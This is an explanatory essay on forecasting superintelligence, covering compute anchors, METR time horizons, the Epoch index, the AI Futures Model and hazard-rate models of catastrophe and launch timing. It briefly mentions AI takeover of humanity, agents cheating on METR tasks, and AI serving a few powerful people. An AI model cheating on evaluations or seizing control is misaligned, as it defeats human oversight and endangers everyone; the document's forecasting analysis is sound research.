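A few forecasting questions are indirectly about groups. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute on whether AI could compress years of AI progress into months, and the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers related questions. AI that sped up the whole field would do more work than the field does now, but only in AI research. An AI takeover would require AI to defeat governments, but not to outperform most other institutions.

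| Milestone | Source | Forecast | Does AI have to beat an organisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does most professions as well as a typical person | Müller and Bostrom | 50% by 2040–2050 | No |
| Greatly surpasses every human in most professions | Müller and Bostrom | 75% within 30 years of the milestone above | No |
| Does every task better and more cheaply than workers | AI Impacts | 50% by 2047 | Unclear |
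| Can do every occupation | AI Impacts | 50% by 2116 | No |
| Beats strong professionals at non-physical work | Forecasting Research Institute | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, if before 2100 | No |
| Passes four tests, including building a model car | Metaculus | About 2033 | No |
| Makes a Nobel-level discovery | Sacher and colleagues | By 2030, according to 39% of US adults | No |
| Minimal AGI | Legg | 65% before 2028 | No |
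| Full range of human cognitive abilities | Hassabis | Two to three years | No |
| Superintelligence | Patel | By 2030 | Depends on the definition |
| Compresses years of AI progress into months | METR | A chance, not a date | Yes, in one field |
| Takes over from humanity | Christiano | Possible within 6 to 12 months | Yes, in a conflict |

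## Forecasts from trends and models

Researchers can also calculate a date instead of asking people for one. They choose something measurable that has grown steadily, decide what level it has to reach, and work out when it will get there. Readers can check each number and see which ones matter most, usually the growth rate and the target level, which are both partly guesses.

### Comparing computers with brains

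One of the best-known early calculations does compare machines with all of humanity. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that a human brain does about 10^16 calculations a second. Ten billion people would then do

10^16 × 10^10 = 10^26

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy as much computing power as all human brains together by the mid-2040s. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on computers by then, each year's new machines would have a billion times that power. He therefore dated the "singularity", a profound and disruptive change in what people can do, to 2045.

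Hardware has improved more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. He thought $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing by about 2020. An H100 chip does about 2 × 10^15 operations a second and cost roughly $30,000 when new, so $1,000 bought less than a hundredth of a brain's worth. A bigger weakness is that he added up brains as if people needed no organisation. Computing power also does nothing without suitable software.

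Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to account for software in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". Each anchor uses a quantity from biology to guess how much computing it takes to train AI that can do a skilled professional's work. The lowest of the six is the computing a brain does between birth and adulthood, or about 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds:

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24

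The highest anchor, about 10^41 computing operations, covers all the brains in the history of evolution. Cotra weighted the anchors by plausibility and estimated when someone could afford each amount of computing, given future budgets, chip prices and algorithms. The median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and Cotra moved it to about 2040 two years later.

Cotra's forecasts for budgets and chip prices turned out to be close, but the one for algorithms was much too low. It relied mainly on a study of one image-recognition task and implied gains of about 30% a year. Later estimates are nearer 200%, which is the threefold gain that Genewein and colleagues use. Suppose effective compute has to grow a millionfold, and bigger budgets and cheaper chips together multiply it by 1.9 each year. With Cotra's figure for algorithms, that takes

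ln 1,000,000 / ln(1.9 × 1.3) ≈ 15 years

With the later figure it takes about eight. The lowest anchor has also turned out to be too low, as Cotra expected. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times that much computing, but the model still can't replace skilled professionals in general.

### METR's time horizon

Many forecasters now extrapolate what AI can do instead of how much computing it uses. Their favourite measure is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model usually finishes these tasks much faster than the expert.

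METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it:

1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages their successful times to get the length of each task.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check its work for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds where it crosses 50%.

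The curve has the form

odds of success = (*h* / *t*)^*k*

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But its horizon for 80% success was only about an hour, as Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Success at 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which makes *k* about 0.56. On the same curve, Opus 4.6 would reach 98% success only on tasks of about 40 seconds.

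That last figure is only an illustration, because METR doesn't have enough tasks to measure reliability that high. But METR (2026) points out that some work isn't worth automating below 98% reliability, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a company can hand over every task of up to 12 hours to AI.

From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that it doubled every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that it grew at a rate of tenfold a year in early 2026, doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of spending on computing and can no longer grow as fast. Many forecasters now use a doubling time of about four months.

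Long tasks are hard to score because METR would have to pay several experts to spend days or weeks on each one, and some would fail. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon was therefore wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considered any result above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in summer 2026.

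The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), a blog post by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons also differ between fields, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves reading a computer screen than for software.

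### Extrapolating the trend by hand

Suppose the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and has to reach one working year, or 2,000 hours. That requires

log₂(2,000 / 12) ≈ 7.4 doublings

If each doubling takes four months, reaching the target would take about 30 months, until mid-2028. The table shows the year for other targets and doubling times. The target in the last row is the combined hours of everyone in a group like the one Genewein and colleagues describe.

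| Horizon to reach | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 2029 | 2032 | 2036 |
| Ten working years for 20,000 people (400 million hours) | 2034 | 2040 | 2051 |

The doubling time could also change along the way. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into

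4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

If each takes 10% longer instead, the horizon after 40 months is only about one working year. There is little data to show which is closer to the truth.

People who expect the doublings to get faster argue that an AI with the skills to plan a task that takes several weeks could also manage one that takes several months. A commenter on Todd's post disagrees, because a junior programmer who handles such tasks well still can't direct a project with a million lines of code.

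### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks by treating them as exams of different difficulty. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the benchmark and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so models that took different tests can share one scale. Epoch AI fixed the units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

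The best score had been rising by about 15 points a year in summer 2026. Since 6.5 points correspond to a factor of *e* in effective compute, that is a yearly gain of

e^(15 / 6.5) ≈ 10

which matches the tenfold estimate from Genewein and colleagues. On Anthropic's own version of the index, METR found that the pace had increased from about 15 points a year to about 29, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article. If the same relation holds there, Anthropic's effective compute is growing almost 90-fold a year.

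In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to early results and checked how well it predicted later ones. Progress had accelerated on three of four measures, including the index and METR's horizon. The best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well, so the data can't show whether the acceleration will continue.

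The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. The fourth, which comes from a test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, did not accelerate.

The index and the time horizon can also give different estimates. Todd calculated from Anthropic's index that Mythos should have an 80% time horizon of about six hours, but METR measured 3.1 hours. That difference is about one doubling, or four months of progress.

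### Why neither scale can show when AI outperforms institutions

METR compares AI with one person working alone. Its tasks don't test working with other people, which most months-long jobs involve. It also excludes tasks that people could easily divide, so solving a thousand one-hour problems still counts as a one-hour task. Dividing work is much of what institutions are good at. The last two rows of the table measure the same ten-year project, first by how long it lasts and then by the total hours everyone works. The current pace gives 2029 for the first measure and 2034 for the second, but neither date is a forecast of when AI would outperform the group.

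The Epoch index has a different problem. A company's staff could take all 37 benchmarks and calculate a score, but a good team of specialists might get nearly everything right. For a perfect score on every benchmark, the formula's best estimate of ability is infinite, so the index couldn't measure how good the team really was. Its points may also be unequal in size. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature.

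To place institutions on either scale, researchers would need to test real teams on tasks where a good team beats its best member.

### How the AI Futures Model works

A simple trend line leaves out the effect of AI on AI research. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, tries to include this effect by simulating a leading AI company in three stages.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, AI so good at programming that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The group originally predicted when this would happen from METR's time horizons, which meant guessing how long a horizon would be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo guessed an 80% horizon of three years, then cut it to one year after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

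Since August 2026 the group has relied more on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Lifland and colleagues assume in their simplest version that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The wait is then

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. If uplift had already been 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April, the wait would be only 13 months. If it had been 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the wait would be 44 months. A third method uses AI companies' revenue. All three gave Kokotajlo similar dates, but he chose the inputs for each, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

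In the second stage, AI takes over research judgment, which means deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. In the model, better judgment means more progress from each experiment, and the forecasters estimate that a top researcher gets about four times as much as a typical one. This stage ends at the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

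The evidence on research judgment is mixed. In preliminary tests, P-Zero Research found that Claude Opus 5 did about as well as human experts when the right decision could be checked. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included less well-defined work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

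The third stage is the intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research. Scarce computing power, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and the time it takes to train a new model all slow it. The group added training time to the simulation in August. The stage leads to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then to superintelligence. The simulation leaves out faster chip production and growth in the wider economy. In January 2026, Eli Lifland put his own TED-AI date 1.5 years earlier than the model's to account for these omissions.

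Each forecaster runs the simulation many times with different inputs and adjusts the results using their own judgment. The resulting forecasts can span decades. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

### How the group's forecasts changed

When the group published *AI 2027* in April 2025, its members considered 2027 one of the most likely years for the explosion, but their median estimates were later. The table shows the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought each milestone had a 50% chance of being reached.

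| Date of forecast | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo | Automated Coder: Lifland | TED-AI: Kokotajlo | TED-AI: Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | – | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | – | – |

The forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 partly because they corrected their model, as the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains. A METR trial had also found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. They later revised this to about 75%.

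By spring, the forecast dates were moving earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. They also gave some weight to the rapid growth in sales of coding agents.

The largest change came in November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. From METR's figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. The 1.9-fold speedup on Anthropic's index, with 80% of the increase due to AI, gives about the same answer:

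1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All the forecasters now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

They used several methods to date SAR:

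| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
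| Keep only the simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

These methods are far from independent, because most use METR's estimate or figures from Anthropic. The last method keeps only simulations that were very unlikely under the model. When the group also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

Anyone who trusted the old model had reason to doubt the new evidence. Suppose METR would report a speedup this large 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Starting from a 4% chance, the probability that it is real would rise only to

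(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

Lifland and colleagues instead decided that their model had been wrong. They may be right, since little data on automated research existed when they built it. But they haven't established what was wrong with it, which makes its predictions for later stages harder to trust.

### If the acceleration compounds

In November, Cotra made a simpler argument from the same assessment. If AI has made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, the next models should arrive sooner and make those researchers even more productive. Cotra concluded that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year.

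A small calculation shows how this could happen. At twice the old speed, a year's worth of progress takes six months. If the next year's worth takes half as long, and so on, the total is

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

The result depends heavily on how strongly the acceleration compounds. If each year's worth of progress takes 10% less time than the last, instead of 50% less, the same sum comes to five years. AI would then make only about two years' worth of progress in the first 12 months. Nobody has measured this rate, and it could fall as ideas get harder to find.

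Some sceptics doubt that benchmarks reflect real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the extrapolated horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September, Naam's extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate implies about 12 minutes.

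A gap like this wouldn't necessarily delay AI for long. If both horizons doubled every four months, the real one would reach any given length

4 × log₂ 33 ≈ 20 months

after the benchmark one. Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than predicted between June and October. Four months is a short period, though, and Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. Its models could be further ahead, or staff at the other companies could be giving AI some tasks that nobody could complete.

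dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, accepts Anthropic's benchmark scores but found that a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits them well. If AI caused 80% of that increase in pace, it would have sped up progress by a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.7.

Mowshowitz agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's assessment after ignoring earlier evidence, and warns that small changes in acceleration can move the predicted dates a lot. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown.

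### From the top expert to the institution

All these models need a further step from AI that outperforms individuals to AI that outperforms organised groups. SAR comes closest to comparing organisations, because it compares a company whose researchers are AIs with one whose researchers are the best humans, but it covers only AI research. TED-AI covers nearly all cognitive work but compares AI with individual experts, who might still outperform it as a team.

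*AI 2027* defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, as Lifland explains in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI reaches this level about a year after it automates coding. Such AI would probably outperform most institutions, especially if developers ran many copies, but the definition doesn't require it to.

| Forecast | What the AI has to match or beat | What the forecaster must assume about institutions |
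|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | The computing power of all human brains | Brains add up without organisation |
| Cotra's biological anchors | A skilled professional | Many copies can do an organisation's work |
| AI Futures Project: SAR | The best human researchers, as a company's staff | Success in AI research carries over to other fields |
| AI Futures Project: TED-AI | Top experts, one at a time | Copies with expert skills also work well together |
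| Cotra's 2026 extrapolation | Superintelligence | Research keeps accelerating until AI is good enough |

How long this last step takes depends on how much AI must improve after matching top experts. If copies of TED-AI worked together as well as the best human teams, they might outperform institutions almost immediately. If they first needed a thousand times as much effective compute, the step would take three years at tenfold annual growth, or about a year and a half at the faster pace that METR's figures for Anthropic imply. None of these forecasts includes a measurement of how much improvement is needed.

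## Estimating which comes first, catastrophe or superintelligence

The chance that a catastrophe comes before superintelligence depends on how likely a catastrophe is each year and how many years pass until superintelligence. Forecasters often estimate these separately. For example, the 2022 tournament asked about catastrophes by 2100, and LEAP's Wave 8 asked when AGI would arrive. Using such forecasts requires combining answers to different questions from different people.

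The simplest way to do this uses two hazard rates. A hazard rate is the probability per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Let *h* be the hazard rate for a catastrophe and *λ* the hazard rate for the arrival of superintelligence. If both stay constant, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is

*h* / (*h* + *λ*)

The median wait for superintelligence is ln 2 / *λ*, so a median of two years means that *λ* is about 0.35. With a 0.5% yearly risk of catastrophe, the chance that catastrophe comes first is

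0.005 / (0.005 + 0.35) ≈ 1.4%

| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Median arrival in 2 years | Median arrival in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 1.4% | 13% |
| 2% | 5.5% | 37% |

The rates of 0.5% and 2% are only illustrations. The lowest rate, 0.15%, is roughly what the tournament's experts implied for a nuclear war or an engineered pathogen that kills a tenth of humanity. The LEAP experts' answers imply an even chance of AGI by about 2057. Combining that date with the 0.15% rate gives a 6% chance that such a catastrophe comes before AGI. The chance that it comes before superintelligence would be somewhat higher.

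### What the formula leaves out

When the yearly risk of a catastrophe is small, the chance that one comes before superintelligence is roughly that risk multiplied by the average wait for superintelligence, which can be much longer than the median wait. Suppose there is an 80% chance that superintelligence arrives in two years and a 20% chance that it takes 40. The median wait is two years but the average is 9.6, and with a yearly risk of 0.5%, the chance of a catastrophe first is 4.4%. If superintelligence were certain to arrive in two years, that chance would be 1%. Someone who expects superintelligence soon but isn't sure should therefore worry more about earlier catastrophes than the median suggests.

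The yearly risk may also rise as weaker AI improves. If it starts at 0.5% and grows by half each year, the total over two years is 1.2%, only slightly more than the 1% from a constant rate. Over ten years, the total is 45% instead of 5%. Such fast growth probably wouldn't last a decade, because people would build defences. Still, a rising risk matters much more if superintelligence is far away.

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, calculates the risk from the number of people who could end civilisation. If 3,000 molecular biologists know how, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it in a given year, the yearly risk is

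3,000 × 0.000001 = 0.3%

and civilisation has a median of 231 years left. If specialised software gave 30,000 people the same ability, the risk would be 3% and the median 23 years. With superintelligence a median of 20 years away, the chance of a catastrophe coming first would rise from 8% to 46%.

Sotos goes further and argues that superintelligence itself hardly matters, because a superintelligence as dangerous as one of the 3,000 biologists would shorten civilisation's median lifespan by only 28 days. But this assumes that a superintelligence would be no more dangerous than one biologist. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which is as dangerous as 50,000 biologists, and replies that a world with that many dangerous people is more likely and would come sooner. Yet adding such a system to the world with 3,000 would cut the median from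 231 years to 13. The calculation therefore gives good reason to worry about weaker AI, but it doesn't justify ignoring superintelligence.

The two hazard rates are probably related as well. Fast AI progress would bring superintelligence sooner and make the years before it more dangerous. Suppose there is an even chance of a two-year or a 20-year median, and of a 0.5% or a 2% yearly risk. If these are unrelated, the chance of a catastrophe first is the average of the four results in the table, or 14%. If the higher risk always comes with the shorter wait, it is only

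(5.5% + 13%) / 2 ≈ 9%

because the world is never very dangerous for very long. The relation could also run the other way. A war over chip factories, for example, would be a sign of high risk and would delay superintelligence too.

Coming first doesn't mean coming instead. Suppose each attempt to reach superintelligence has a 13% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that after nine in ten catastrophes people rebuild and try again with the same odds. The chance that they eventually succeed is

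0.87 / (1 − 0.13 × 0.9) ≈ 98.5%

The odds might change. Survivors might be more careful, or they might struggle because earlier generations had used up the coal and oil that were easiest to extract. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and dangerous biotechnology again. If such disasters kept recurring, one of the repeats would presumably end in a permanent catastrophe.

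A gradual loss of human influence has no single date, and neither do the accumulative catastrophes described in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, so asking whether they will come before superintelligence may make no sense. A more useful question for forecasters would be how much influence people will still have when superintelligence arrives, using a measure such as labour's share of GDP that year.

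### State risks and step risks

Even a perfect estimate of which comes first wouldn't show whether to slow AI down, because superintelligence could itself cause a catastrophe. In his 2014 book, Bostrom separated two kinds of risk, which EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains. A state risk grows with the time people spend exposed to it. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from a transition, such as switching on the first superintelligence, and doesn't generally depend on how long the transition takes. Delaying superintelligence adds state risk, but it can reduce the step risk if researchers use the time to make AI safer.

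In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers this chance by about one percentage point. McAleese puts the state risk from natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage at 0.003% a year, using Ord's estimates. On these estimates, delaying superintelligence by a year would prevent about 300 times as much risk as it added.

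The comparison changes when other new technologies bring step risks of their own. From Ord's figures, McAleese calculates a risk of about 8% this century from engineered pandemics and from dangers nobody has foreseen. A safe superintelligence could help people through those transitions, so delaying it might mean facing them without help. Suppose a delay exposes humanity to the whole 8% before superintelligence arrives with a risk of *x*. The chance of surviving both is

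0.92 × (1 − *x*)

If launching now has a 50% risk, waiting is better once research lowers *x* below 46%, which takes a little over four years at one percentage point a year. But if launching now has only a 10% risk, research would have to lower *x* to about 2%. The case for delay depends heavily on how dangerous superintelligence would be today.

The distinction isn't always clear in practice. Learning to engineer a pandemic is a step, but it creates a state risk, because people can misuse the knowledge in any later year. McAleese's yearly figure of 0.003% leaves this risk out, so it is probably too low for a world in which biotechnology keeps spreading.

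Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, looks for the best time to launch. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the chance of a safe launch grows more slowly, in proportion, than the background risk accumulates. If the AI risk falls by a tenth each year (a continuous rate of 0.105), the best time to launch is when it reaches

*h* / (*h* + 0.105)

With a background risk of 0.5% a year, that is 4.5%. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more risk, because they are also likely to die of other causes.

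### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what those people should do. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In his model, people today have 40 years left on average, so their risk of death is 2.5% a year. He models superintelligence as either killing everyone or leading to medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, in which case they live another 1,400 years on average.

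Suppose people must choose between launching now with a risk *x* and never launching. Launching gives them a longer life on average if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait for AI to become safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before launch, *m*₁ the risk after a successful launch and *r* the continuous rate at which the AI risk falls. Life expectancy is highest if they launch when the AI risk reaches

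(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If the AI risk falls by a tenth each year, this comes to about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to that level. The table compares this with Binder's rule, which counts only threats to humanity as a whole.

| What people risk by waiting | Yearly rate | AI risk at the best launch time | Wait if the AI risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's future, using McAleese's state risk | 0.003% | 0.03% | 71 years |
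| Humanity's future, illustrative | 0.5% | 4.5% | 23 years |
| Humanity's future, illustrative | 2% | 16% | 11 years |
| The life of an average person alive today (Bostrom) | 2.5% | 19% | 9.4 years |

Bostrom recommends long waits only when the starting risk is very high and safety research makes steady but fairly slow progress. People soon have little left to gain by waiting if progress is very fast, and they would die before it helped them if it is very slow. If the starting risk is 20% and falls by a tenth a year, the best wait is only eight months.

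Some results depend heavily on how people value their future. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, people who count every year of life equally should launch superintelligence at once. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, they should wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, they should again launch at once. And if extra years matter less to people who already expect many, they should wait 4.4 years.

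In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. In one example, AGI is five years away, and the risk falls from 20% to about 15% by the time it arrives. Tests on the finished system cut the risk to about 11% over the next 3.6 months, and progress then slows. The best pause in this case is about nine months. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth": develop AGI quickly, then pause briefly before using it widely.

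The pause should be shorter if AI just below AGI makes the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make bioweapons or by provoking a war. If the death rate doubled when AGI became possible, the nine-month pause would shrink to 3.6 months. Bostrom doesn't recommend a particular policy, and he warns that a badly designed pause could move research into secret military projects or turn into a permanent ban.

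### Objections to the timing model

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are alive today, so his model gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the forum user habryka objects that by the same reasoning earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, which would probably have ended humanity long ago. Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse this view as the whole of ethics, but that it may be one part of a better one, and that governments also spend far more on current citizens than on the distant future. But even modest concern for future people could make the best wait much longer, as the table suggests.

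The model also measures how long and how well people live, not what they want. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, notes that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answers that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, so concern for relatives may roughly cancel out. His answer doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue, which he leaves for a separate analysis.

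In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Unlike a patient who can refuse surgery, nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. Another commenter, cousin_it, argues that some outcomes are worse than death. If AI obeyed a few powerful people, everyone else could end up in permanent servitude, and including that possibility would favour more caution.

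### Whether faster growth makes people safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner study how technology in general changes the background risk, which Bostrom mostly takes as given. In their simplest model, each level of technology has its own hazard rate. If the world has to spend 40 years at a level with a 0.5% annual risk of catastrophe before it reaches a safe one, the total risk is 18%. If technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 20 years and the total risk falls to 10%. If no safe level exists, a catastrophe is eventually certain however fast technology advances.

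They expect wealth to make a safe level possible. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Risk would then rise and later fall, as pollution has in some rich countries. This happens only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough. In one simulation, the risk is 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years. Humanity has a 65% chance of avoiding a permanent catastrophe in that simulation, and jumping ahead ten years raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

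The result also requires all technology to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology accelerates but protective measures don't, and the chance of survival falls to zero. AI could easily cause such uneven acceleration. The result also doesn't hold for step risks, where each major invention carries a fixed risk, because making the same inventions sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may be high, but this doesn't imply that growth should be as fast as possible.

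Rivalry between countries may be a bigger problem for the argument. A commenter called Carl, responding to Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, pointed out that countries, however rich, build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. The draft's model leaves out this fear because it has a single planner, with no rivals, who weighs safety against consumption.

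A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth* argues that stopping could also be safer than continuing if the danger is low now and its peak is very high. At the simulation's present risk of 0.1% a year, a world that stopped inventing things would take about 430 years to reach the 35% cumulative risk that the simulation gives for continuing. At McAleese's 0.003%, it would take about 14,000 years, which is enough time for a lot of safety research. Much of the disagreement about speed therefore depends on how dangerous the world already is, which nobody has measured.
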